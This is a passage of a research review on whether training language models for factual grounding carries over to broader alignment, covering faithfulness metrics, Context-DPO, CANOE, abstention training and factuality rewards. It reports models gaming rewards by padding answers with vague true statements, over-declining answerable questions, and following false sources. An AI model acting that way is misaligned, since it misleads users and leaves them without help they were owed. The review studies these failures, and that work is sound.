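# Do improvements in factual grounding transfer to broader alignment with user intent?

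## What do factual grounding, user intent and transfer mean?

Factual grounding means basing what a language model writes on evidence, either a source it is given or documents that someone uses to check the answer. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. This procedure doesn't ensure that the text is true, so models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present false or unsupported claims as fact. Developers try to reduce this by training models to keep to their sources. They also train models for the much broader aim of alignment with user intent, which means doing what the user wants, including what the user doesn't spell out.

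Transfer is researchers' term for the effect that progress on grounding has on broader alignment with user intent, and it can be positive, absent or negative. An assistant that has learned not to invent a drug dose might also become more open about its own limits, or more careful with dangerous requests. It might equally start repeating its documents rigidly and refusing everything else. Few experiments have tested for transfer directly, and the ones that bear on it use words like "faithful" and "honest" in different senses, so the conclusions depend heavily on how those words are defined.

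### How developers make an assistant

Many developers have built on a recipe that OpenAI researchers published for InstructGPT, an early assistant. It begins with pretraining, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a huge body of mostly internet text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They started with GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors to help train it to follow instructions.

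The contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training came next. For each of some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. For any pair of answers, its training minimised

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

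where r is the score that the reward model assigns to an answer, x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractors preferred and y_l is the other one. The function σ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead. In the last step, reinforcement learning (RL), the assistant answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from its SFT version. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the other.

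In this process, the people who write and rank the answers are the only source of factual accuracy. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses documents as another source. A search program fetches documents that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can draw on them when it answers without any change to its weights.

### Faithfulness, accuracy and honesty

Documents can be wrong, though. The British medicines regulator, MHRA (2014), warned pharmacies about the patient leaflet for Teva's blood-pressure medicine combining irbesartan and hydrochlorothiazide. The leaflet listed the recommended dose as one or two tablets a day, when it was actually one. Suppose a pharmacy runs an assistant with RAG, and the search program fetches this leaflet.

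An answer is faithful if it agrees with the source in the prompt, whether or not the source is true. An answer is factually accurate if it agrees with the facts about the world. A model is honest if what it asserts matches what it internally represents as true, which includes admitting uncertainty.

An answer can be faithful to its source, accurate or honest without being either of the other two. Suppose a patient asks how many tablets to take. The correct dose is one, but the leaflet lists "one or two". An assistant that internally represents the dose as one and yet copies the leaflet's advice is faithful but neither accurate nor honest. If another assistant represents the dose as three because of its pretraining and answers "three", it is honest, but its answer is wrong and contradicts the leaflet. If the patient then insists that the dose is one and this second assistant agrees, its answer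 is accurate by luck, but contradicts both the leaflet and what the assistant represents as true.

Honesty is hard to measure because researchers can't directly observe what a model represents as true, so Ouyang and colleagues instead measured whether the model's statements were true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. It measures accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the belief with what the model states under pressure.

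Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) use a different workaround in *Alignment for Honesty*. They ask the model the same question several times and, in the simplest version of their method, treat the answer as known if enough of the replies are correct. This is practical, but it makes their measure of honesty depend partly on accuracy. The assistant that sincerely but wrongly believes the dose is three tablets would count as not knowing, and their score would reward it only for declining to answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy works only if what the model has learned mostly matches the facts. Where it does not, a model can look more honest simply because it has learned more.

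### Helpful, honest, harmless, and what the user meant

Alignment covers more than truth. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and much of the field has adopted this definition. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details, and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. A harmless one avoids giving offence, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

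Their idea of honesty is broader than the one above. It includes giving accurate information, calibration (being right 80% of the time when claiming 80% confidence), and candour about the assistant's own abilities. If accuracy is part of honesty, then any training that makes answers more accurate makes the model more honest by definition. Defining the two separately lets us test whether improving accuracy also improves honesty.

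Askell and colleagues also expected the parts to conflict. Helping one person build a bomb harms others, and telling someone an unwelcome truth can hurt them. They suggested that honesty might reduce to the other two, since people value it or benefit from it. They listed it separately mainly because they thought it deserved its own attention.

"User intent" is similarly broad. Ouyang and colleagues used it for explicit intentions, such as following an instruction, and for implicit ones, such as staying truthful and not being toxic or otherwise harmful. Their contractors had not written the prompts but had to infer both kinds of intention from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences could differ from what the writer wanted. For example, a contractor who sees "summarise this leaflet" cannot tell whether the request comes from a pharmacist checking the print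 or a patient about to take the medicine.

Suppose a pharmacist asks for a summary of the leaflet's dosage section and a patient asks how much to take. Suppose also that the assistant has read the leaflet correctly and internally represents one tablet as the right dose. Here is how four possible answers fare.

| Answer | Who asked | Faithful | Accurate | Honest | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
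| "One or two tablets a day." | Pharmacist | Yes | Yes, about the leaflet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Patient | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "One tablet a day." | Pharmacist | No | No, about the leaflet | No | No | Doubtful: hides the misprint |
| | Patient | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The leaflet gives one or two tablets a day, but the recommended dose is one." | Pharmacist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
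| | Patient | Yes, about the leaflet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't know." | Pharmacist | No claim to judge | No claim to judge | No | No | Yes |
| | Patient | No claim to judge | No claim to judge | No | No | Doubtful: leaves the misprint standing |

"One tablet a day" is a false report of the document when said to the pharmacist, but a true statement about the drug when said to the patient. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between requests to report a source and requests for advice on what to do. It counts a silent correction as a failure only when the user asked for a report. An answer that restates the source's claim and adds a clearly separate disclaimer passes, so the answer that flags the misprint can serve both people.

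Some graders would disagree. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinated and unsafe output, instructs its grading model to fail any answer with information beyond the supplied text. An answer passes if the text supports it, even if it is incomplete or irrelevant. Under those rules, "one or two tablets a day" passes, but the flagged answer fails because of the clause that protects the patient.

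*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) has an even stricter definition. A faithful model answers when the passage contains enough evidence and abstains when it does not, for instance by replying "I don't know". If the leaflet had no dosage line, "I don't know" would be the only faithful reply. Even a correct answer of "one tablet" would count against the model, because it would suggest that the model was drawing on memory. A developer can call training against any of these graders "grounding", but each one trains the assistant to handle the patient's question differently. This probably explains some of the disagreement over transfer.

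### Measuring transfer

Transfer from one quality, A, to another, B, is a difference between two models:

transfer (A → B) = score on B after training on A − score on B of a compute-matched baseline

A compute-matched baseline is a comparison model that starts from the same weights and gets the same amount of training, but without the intervention being tested.

An invented example shows why the baseline matters. A developer trains an assistant on 10,000 leaflet summaries that experts have checked against the leaflets, and wants to know whether it has become more helpful in general. Raters judge its answers to 100 everyday requests, such as drafting a letter of complaint. They approve 60 answers before the training and 66 after it, a gain of six points. The developer also trains a second copy of the original model for just as long on 10,000 unchecked summaries, and raters approve 68 of its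 answers. Transfer is the difference between the two trained models, 66 − 68 = −2 points. Practice at writing produced the whole gain, and checking the summaries for faithfulness, if anything, reduced it slightly.

"If anything" is the right phrase because a two-point gap on so small a test is within the noise. If the two models answer separate samples of 100 requests, the standard error of the difference is six to seven points. Reliably measuring an effect of this size would take several thousand requests per model.

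A matched baseline is hard to build. Zahraei and colleagues come close in one experiment by running the same training pipeline from the same starting model with and without its safety examples. But removing those examples also shrinks the training set, so matching compute exactly would require replacing them with neutral ones.

The test on B also has to differ from the training data, or it measures only how well the model learned the training task. Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training set. This means the model can't succeed by memorising particular customers' prompts, but the kinds of task remain much the same. Yang and colleagues trained models to admit ignorance using 8,000 trivia questions, then tested them on new questions from the same collection, on other sets of factual questions, and on 1,320 requests for code, summaries,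 song lyrics and the like, chosen because they were far from trivia. Only the last of these tests can show whether training a model to admit ignorance affects its general helpfulness.

An assistant that answers "I don't know" to every question avoids hallucinations without helping users. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform with more than 40 safety and security tests, scores an explicit statement that the model lacks the information as a pass in its hallucination tests and as a fail in its tests for excessive refusal. Someone who runs only the hallucination tests could therefore mistake a model that refuses more often for a better one.

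Yang and colleagues guard against this with an over-conservativeness score, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training and declines afterwards. They set it against a prudence score, the share of questions outside the model's knowledge that it now declines, and average the two:

honesty score = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

An assistant that declines everything has a prudence of 1 and an over-conservativeness of 1, so it gets 0.5. An assistant that never declines has 0 on both and also gets 0.5.

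Answer length can similarly distort a comparison. A short answer contains fewer claims, so a model can reduce its unsupported statements by writing less. But human or automated raters may reward length for its own sake. Askell and colleagues suspected that models trained only to predict preferences pick up trivial cues such as text length. A careful study therefore reports answer length and how often the model declines to answer, alongside its main score.

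### Training to use sources, and merely supplying them

Such numbers can change without any training. *MAM-AI* (2026), which built a RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, rewrote the system's prompt so that the model would stop deflecting questions. With Gemma 4, one of the models tried, the assistant became more forthcoming but less grounded. Refusals that the automatic grader had marked as faithfulness failures fell from 27 to 7, while unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

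Supplying documents is a change of this sort. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, in agitated adults. It answered 20 mg, but the reference answer was 30 mg. With the correct reference page in the prompt, it answered 30 mg. When the researchers changed the page to read 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, and when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. Across more than 1,200 questions, GPT-4o adopted the page's error in 61% of the cases where the page was wrong and the model had been right without it. The documents improved some answers and spoiled others, but neither effect is transfer, because nobody trained the model.

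In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) found a starker version of this in nine newer and older models. They took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with something absurd or toxic, such as a bowling ball or heroin. Without the reports, the models were more likely to choose "uncertain". With the reports in the prompt, they mostly drew the conclusion that the original trials supported, as if the substitute were an ordinary medicine. Mo and colleagues warn that adhering to the evidence more often is not necessarily better here. Given the leaflet, such a model would answer "one or two tablets" to both the pharmacist and the patient.

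Training for grounding, by contrast, changes the model's weights, so it can affect conversations that contain no documents. To isolate these effects, an experimenter has to hold retrieval constant, comparing the trained model with its baseline once with documents in both prompts and once with documents in neither. If only the trained model could search, the experimenter would attribute the effects of search to the training.

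## How are models trained to stick to a source?

To train a model to stick to a source, developers need passages, questions about them, and a way to score the answers. Most methods use similar passages and questions but differ in how they score answers. A model learns to do what the score rewards, and it can get better or worse at everything else without its score changing.

### Early systems that cited their sources

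At first, developers trained models for grounding alongside other aims. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) scored LaMDA, a Google chatbot, on quality, safety and groundedness. Quality was the average of ratings for whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Among replies that made claims about the outside world, groundedness was the percentage that authoritative sources supported. Crowdworkers researched such claims with search and other tools, and LaMDA learned to imitate them. For safety, a classifier trained on crowdworkers' labels filtered out harmful drafts. Scores rose on all three measures, but the main comparison is between the pretrained model and one that had received all of this training, so it can't show whether grounding contributed to safety or quality.

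*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that reads pages from Google Search and writes an answer followed by a word-for-word quote from one of them. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply in a conversation) and supported (the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). The team trained the model on answers that passed both tests, and a reward model then picked the best of up to 64 drafts. Raters found 80% of its answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported. For questions that needed a longer explanation, the best version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, reached 67%.

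OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) had a similar design. As Menick and colleagues describe it, WebGPT chose its own search queries and could combine several quoted claims in one answer, and raters judged that answer as a whole. Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from later in 2022, added rules of conduct. Its raters judged separately whether the evidence supported an answer and whether the answer broke a rule.

GopherCite's answers could be supported by a source without being true. Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. The original model, prompted in a standard question-and-answer format, was truthful more often (31% against 22%), although it was less informative.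 That comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of search. Part of the cause is that few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote a source has little to quote for the true answer.

The reward model also saw only the quote and never the page around it. It could not penalise a quote that misrepresented its source.

### Imitating good answers

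SFT is the simplest way to teach grounding. The developer collects passages with good answers or summaries, and training minimises

loss = −Σ log p( next word of the reference | source, request, words so far )

which falls as the model gives each word of the reference a higher probability. The loss rewards resemblance to the reference and nothing else. If a reference summary contains a detail that the article lacks, the loss rewards the model for inventing it.

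The loss also doesn't depend on where an answer came from. Suppose a passage says the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom, and the question asks for his citizenship. A model that uses the passage and a model that ignores it and answers from memory write the same words, so they get the same loss. When passages are true and about well-known things, training therefore doesn't favor reading them over answering from memory.

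### Passages that are false on purpose

Altered passages can show whether a model is answering from the source or from memory. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database, so that models would probably know them already. They had GPT-4 write a passage around each fact and then swapped in a false detail of the same type. In one example passage, Moore is an American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is the American head of state. When the question is who is head of state of Moore's country, the faithful answer is Komšić, and the answer from memory, which they call stubborn, is Charles III.

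Each such pair becomes training data for DPO:

loss = −log σ( β log[ p(y_w|x) / p₀(y_w|x) ] − β log[ p(y_l|x) / p₀(y_l|x) ] )

Here x is the altered passage with its question, y_w is the faithful answer and y_l is the stubborn one. The model in training assigns probability p to an answer, the original model assigned it p₀, and β controls how far the trained model can move from the original. The loss falls as p/p₀ for the faithful answer rises relative to p/p₀ for the stubborn one.

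Before training, Qwen2-7B, a small open model, followed the altered passage on 24% of single-fact questions. Context-DPO raised this to 74%, while SFT on the faithful answers alone raised it only to 25%. Bi and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see the rejected answer to learn how it differs from the faithful one. That may be too strong, because another team used SFT on different data of the same kind and raised the rate at which a Llama 3 model followed altered passages from 58% to 70%. The amount and settings of training probably matter too.

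What a model learns from these pairs is a rule of precedence: when the passage and memory disagree, follow the passage. It gets no practice in judging whether the passage deserves to win. It gets no credit for pointing out the conflict either, because the test counts an answer as faithful only if it leaves out the true answer. An assistant that reported the misprinted dose and added the correct one would fail. (Whether training a model to contradict what it knows has wider side effects is a separate question, which the research on false answers addresses.)

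### Rewards for checkable answers

RL can train a model on whatever it writes, without a reference for every word, but it needs a reliable scorer. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids human raters by using questions with answers of a word or two, which a program can check. Its method, CANOE, uses 10,000 synthetic examples. In 2,000 the answer appears directly in the passage, in 2,000 the model has to connect several facts, and in 1,000 it has to find the relevant passage in a shuffled mixture. The remaining 5,000 are versions of these tasks with false details.

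The model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short one. For each prompt it produces seven such responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score has three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

reward = accuracy + proxy + format

The accuracy reward checks that the short answer exactly matches the expected one, and the format reward checks that the response has all the required parts. A program can't easily check whether the long answer is faithful to the passage, so the proxy reward tests this indirectly. The model answers the question again with the long answer in place of the passage. If the long answer is "Super Mario originated from Japan" and the model now replies "Japan", the expected answer, the long answer earns the proxy reward.

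When Si and colleagues trained a model on short answers alone, it learned to copy fragments. Asked to summarise an article about the revival of a struggling comedy club, it wrote "Comedy clubs". The article supports every word of that summary. On average, GPT-4o graded the quality of the model's long answers at 64.3 out of 100 before any training, 23.5 after training on short answers alone, and 79.7 after full CANOE training.

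The proxy also misses invented facts, since a long answer with the right fact and three invented ones would still earn the point. An alternative is to check long answers against retrieved documents, which mainly affects helpfulness.

CANOE also gives some idea of how much the false passages contribute. When Si and colleagues replaced them with true ones, accuracy on short answers still rose from 52% to 68%, about three quarters of the gain from the full mixture, which reached 73%. The share of long answers with no unsupported statement rose from 67% to 70%, less than half of the gain from the full mixture, which reached 75%. The proxy reward may explain why true passages helped less with long answers. When the passage is true, the model can pass the second round from memory even if its long answer is useless. A false passage prevents this.

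### Rewarding "I don't know"

Every CANOE question and every Context-DPO pair has an answer in its passage, so neither method rewards a model for declining to answer. GopherCite can output "I don't know", but only because a filter substitutes those words when the reward model's score is too low. With the filter set to let through 70% of questions, more than 90% of its short answers were plausible and supported.

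*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* trains the decision itself. Each question comes with two nearly identical passages, one containing the evidence and one without it. One passage, for instance, dates compulsory education in Massachusetts to 1852, and its twin leaves out the state and the year. Asked when Massachusetts first required schooling, a model might give any of three answers:

| Answer | Passage includes the year | Passage omits the year |
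|---|---|---|
| "1852" | +1 | −1 |
| "1862" | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |

The wrong answer "1862" is better than declining if the evidence is there and no worse than the truth if it isn't.

These values determine how sure a model should be before it answers. Let p be the probability that the passage contains the evidence, and q the probability that the model would then answer correctly. The average rewards are

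answering: pq − (1 − p)

declining: (1 − p) − p

so answering pays when p > 2/(3 + q). A model that always reads the evidence correctly (q = 1) should answer once p exceeds one half. A model that always misreads it (q = 0) should still answer once p exceeds two thirds, because a wrong answer then costs nothing and declining costs a point. The researchers also tried a version in which a wrong answer costs a point even when the evidence is there. That moves the threshold to 1/(1 + q), and a model that always misreads would never gain by answering.

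The mixture of training questions mattered enormously. The researchers varied the share of training passages that contained the evidence and tested each model on four sets of paired passages. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, under the reward in the table above:

| Training passages with evidence | Answers without evidence | Declines despite evidence | Right on both passages |
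|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 9% | 33% |
| 0% | 5% | 74% | 0% |
| 25% | 16% | 16% | 53% |
| 50% | 13% | 14% | 62% |
| 75% | 37% | 6% | 49% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the hardest to do well on, because a model can do well on half of each pair by always answering or always declining. The two extreme mixtures produced models that came close to doing one or the other.

Balancing passages with and without evidence isn't enough if the two kinds come with different types of question. In another run, the passages with evidence all came from multi-step questions and those without it from single-fact questions. Llama-3.1-8B apparently learned to recognise the type of question. It declined 62% of single-fact questions whose passages contained the answer and answered 63% of multi-step questions whose passages didn't. Swapping the question types reversed the pattern and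 made it worse, with 96% of answerable multi-step questions declined. Training on matched pairs reduced all of these error rates to between 8% and 18%.

These runs are also the closest this literature comes to a compute-matched comparison, because they use the same model, algorithm and reward and differ only in their data.

### Does faithfulness carry over?

Results on new tasks depend on how new the task is. After Context-DPO, Qwen2-7B gave the altered answer on 93% of questions from a different collection of altered passages, up from 55%. Bi and colleagues also tested what they call instruction following, where the prompt supplies a new "fact" and the model has to reason from it. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Both tests still require the model to prefer the prompt over its memory, so they show that this preference generalises but provide little evidence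 about instruction following in general.

In a harder comparison, Si and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, in three ways and tested each version on material further from the training data. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last three give the share of responses in which an automatic checker found no unsupported statement.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | Context-DPO | CANOE |
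|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered passages, short answers | 58% | 70% | 73% | 81% |
| Altered passages, multiple choice | 52% | 43% | 38% | 75% |
| Questions with search results | 45% | 21% | 44% | 52% |
| News summaries | 64% | 62% | 65% | 74% |
| Simplified text | 77% | 74% | 78% | 84% |
| Long answers to questions | 59% | 55% | 59% | 65% |

SFT and Context-DPO raised scores on the task that resembled their training but lowered them on multiple-choice questions, even though the passages for those questions also contained deliberate falsehoods. A Qwen model showed the same drop. CANOE raised scores in every row of the table. It also helped in Chinese, where a GPT-4o grader's scores for meeting summaries rose from 42 to 65. The table probably overstates the effect of CANOE's training alone, because the CANOE models ran with their training prompt, which makes them reason before answering, while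 the other models had different prompts.

Training on short answers alone did not improve longer ones. In the last three rows, Context-DPO gained about a point at most and SFT lost between two and three, while CANOE, the only method with a reward for the long answer, gained between six and ten. Transfer from long answers to short ones was inconsistent. When Si and colleagues used SCOPE, another team's preference method, to train the Llama and Qwen models on news summaries, both models' summaries became more faithful. On short questions about altered passages, however, the Llama model improved from 58% to 65% and the Qwen model fell from 61% to 48%.

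The evidence suggests that training without unanswerable questions makes models more likely to answer such questions when they should decline. Neither Bi and colleagues nor Si and colleagues tested for this, but *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* reports similar training runs, in which every passage contained the evidence and declining scored the same as a wrong answer, as it does under CANOE's accuracy reward. Two of its test sets use passages from Bi and colleagues' collection with the evidence removed. Llama-3.1-8B answered a little under half of those questions before training and about 97% afterwards. The effect was much smaller for Qwen3-4B, which went from 28% to about 40%.

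In one example from Si and colleagues, a passage describes a sitcom character who shouts "Opa!" after breaking plates, and the question is what Greeks say when they break plates. Before CANOE training, the model replied that the passage doesn't specify. After training, it inferred that Greeks might say "Opa!", which the researchers consider the better answer. A reader who wanted only what the source supports could reasonably disagree.

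When training includes unanswerable questions, learning to decline carries over to other kinds of passages. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on matched pairs of ordinary passages, with no deliberate falsehoods. On altered passages not used in training, the share of questions it got right on both passages in a pair rose from 19% to 42%. It still failed on most questions, mainly because it gave the wrong answer when the altered evidence was present.

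Context-DPO and CANOE changed models' accuracy little when there was no source to follow. Bi and colleagues gave four models multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA before and after Context-DPO. The average score fell by 0.6 points, and the largest fall, two points for Mistral-7B, is small enough to be chance on a test of about 800 questions. Si and colleagues removed the passages from a set of science questions and found that CANOE left accuracy roughly unchanged. Training the models to follow passages, even false ones, evidently didn't erase what they knew or teach them new facts.

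Training a model to decline may slightly reduce its general abilities. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* reports that these abilities stayed comparable, which was true for most models and tests. On MMLU-Pro, however, a broad multiple-choice exam without passages, all three models in the mixture experiment scored lowest after training only on passages that lacked the evidence and highest after training only on passages that contained it. The gap was one to two points for the two Llama models and nearly five for Qwen3-4B (30.9% against 35.7%). With the balanced mixture, which produced the most faithful models, Qwen3-4B scored 32.3%, compared with 34.9% before training.

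## Does grounding training make models more or less helpful?

Training a model only to avoid unsupported statements usually makes its answers less helpful, because the easiest ways to avoid errors are to write less and to make true but irrelevant statements. Researchers have prevented most of this loss by mixing in other training data, limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour, or rewarding useful content directly. The size of the loss also depends on how researchers measure helpfulness, and the usual measures are barely affected by whether an answer is true.

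### Training on one skill at a time

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow instructions and to stay faithful to supplied passages, one skill after the other, in both orders. They first trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to answer questions and summarise news from supplied passages, then trained it on about 257,000 general instructions and conversations without passages. For the opposite order, they started with Vicuna-7B, which other researchers had made by training LLaMA-7B on user conversations, and trained it on the passage tasks. GPT-4 rated how well each model followed open-ended instructions. A separate classifier estimated whether the passages implied the models' summaries and full-sentence answers.

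Instruction training raised LLaMA's instruction score from 0.30 to 0.74 but cut its faithfulness from 0.82 to 0.55. The drop in faithfulness seems odd because every passage task included an instruction not to add information beyond the passages. A model that had simply become better at following instructions should have followed that one too. Passage training had the opposite effect on Vicuna, whose instruction score fell by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49.

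Length could explain some of this. Reference answers averaged six tokens (words or pieces of words) in one passage task and 76 in the news task, against 305 in the instruction data, so Vicuna may have learned to give short answers and scored lower for it. Its score fell by 36.8% on a random sample of requests, but by 22.0% on requests where its answers had stayed about the same length. Brevity therefore accounts for perhaps two fifths of the loss. This estimate is rough because the second group probably contains more requests that need only a short answer. LLaMA's faithfulness also fell substantially among answers no longer than the reference, and fell further among much longer ones.

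Both experiments compare a model with its earlier self, without a compute-matched baseline. A run that mixed the two kinds of data helps to interpret them:

| Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Trained on passage tasks only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Trained on both kinds of data | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Trained on both, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Mixing recovered most of the lost instruction score and barely reduced faithfulness. Wu and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between the two skills, but it looks milder in these numbers. Vicuna seems to have become worse at following open-ended instructions mainly because its second round of training contained none.

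Their own remedy, RESET, starts from the mixed model. The model writes several answers to each training prompt, with different amounts of randomness, and automatic judges score each one:

score = task performance + 2 × (instruction score or faithfulness, depending on the task)

The model then trains on the best answer to each prompt. RESET-S draws more candidate answers and keeps only 2,000 of the best ones, compared with 8,000 in the first version. Faithfulness rose to 0.92, but the same classifier selected the training answers and graded the result, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to score well on that classifier. With 300 prompts, the differences between the instruction scores of 0.75, 0.77 and 0.79 are too small to mean much.

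### A reward of 0 or 1

Mixing data works when a developer has good examples of both skills. With reinforcement learning, the developer has to put the balance into the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, wanted to reduce hallucination in two finished assistants, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, without losing anything else. Their models answer from memory. Documents serve only to check the answers, so the training targets factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to a source in the prompt. It has four steps:

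1. Before training, the team selects real user requests that call for checkable facts. It searches Google with an existing reply to each request, stores up to ten web pages, and drops any request with fewer than three.
2. During training, the model writes eight answers to each request. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant chunks of the stored pages.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with those chunks. If it finds a contradiction, the reward is 0. Otherwise the reward is 1, even if the answer leaves things out or includes claims that the pages don't mention.
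4. As in CANOE, training favours answers that score above their group's average. A penalty limits drift from the original model.

The full objective is to maximise the average of

r − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

where r is the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models assign probabilities to the text that the trained model writes, and β sets the price of that difference. If two of eight answers pass, training pushes those two up and the other six down. One wrong date costs an answer as much as a page of inventions would. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the reward gives no reason to prefer any of them.

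The team compared this binary reward with a continuous one based on VeriScore, an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence on each, and measures the share with support. A third run used a language model's 0-to-10 grade for overall quality as the reward. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Hallucination is the percentage of claims in long answers that fail a check against documents, so lower is better. Higher is better in the other columns.

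| Reward | Hallucination | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 54.7 | 18.7 | 87.2 | 61.6 |
| Overall quality | 65.4 | 55.0 | 18.0 | 82.2 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.2 | 14.9 | 88.7 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5 | 53.9 | 17.9 | 85.2 | 62.2 |

In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model acts as judge, comparing the tested model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's, and the scores are adjusted for length or style. IFEval contains 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The ten-test average also covers knowledge, reasoning and coding.

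Training with the binary reward barely lowers the AlpacaEval score, while training with VeriScore lowers it by 12.5 points. On IFEval, however, the VeriScore model scores highest and the binary model scores two points below the original. Gaps of two points on 500 prompts could easily be chance, but the VeriScore model could clearly still follow explicit instructions, even though the AlpacaEval grader rated its answers lower. Someone who needs a reply in a fixed format would therefore choose a different model from someone who wants a full explanation.

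The run rewarded for overall quality is the closest to a compute-matched baseline here, since it used the same starting model and algorithm. Compared with that run, the model trained with the binary reward scored 1.1 points lower on AlpacaEval, 0.1 lower on Arena-Hard and 3.0 higher on IFEval. The baseline isn't neutral, because it was itself trained for quality, but the comparison gives little sign of a large effect in either direction.

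Two caveats apply to the binary reward's good result. The team stopped a run when any of the ten general tests fell by more than 10%, so the study partly selected for models without large losses. The damage from VeriScore also varied by model. On Qwen3-4B, training with VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points, while training with the binary reward raised it by 1.3.

None of the study's 14 benchmarks tests harmlessness, so the trained models could have become more or less likely to help with a dangerous request without changing their scores.

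### How the reward shapes the answer

Grounding training can make a model more accurate with almost no loss of correct information, as it did for Qwen3-8B's biographies. Before training with the binary reward, the average biography contained 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct. Afterwards it contained 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. The number of claims that failed the check fell from 21.2 to 5.0, and the share that were correct rose from 29% to 63%.

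Anyone relying on such a biography would find the second version much more useful, yet the AlpacaEval score hardly moved. AlpacaEval uses different kinds of requests, but its grader may also miss factual errors. In an example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting the false statement in an answer raised the quality grader's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A model can therefore become more useful even if its AlpacaEval score stays flat.

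The VeriScore reward can rise even if the model corrects no errors. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and three are wrong, so 70% are supported. If the model adds 20 safe statements, such as that the subject worked hard and influenced others, support rises to 27 out of 30, or 90%, but all three errors remain. Under the binary reward, both versions score 0 as long as the checker catches an error, so the model can improve its score only by removing the errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw the model trained with VeriScore drift towards vague and irrelevant true statements like these.

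The checker's mistakes also push models toward vague answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained with VeriScore as its reward loses credit for true details that a search fails to confirm, so generalities are safer. A check for contradictions is more lenient, because missing evidence doesn't lower the answer's score.

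The Meta researchers who introduced VeriScore as a reward for this kind of training had met the problem themselves. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early model that they asked about Leon Wildes. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that it had few details about his work, and then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Their solution was a reward with three parts:

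reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

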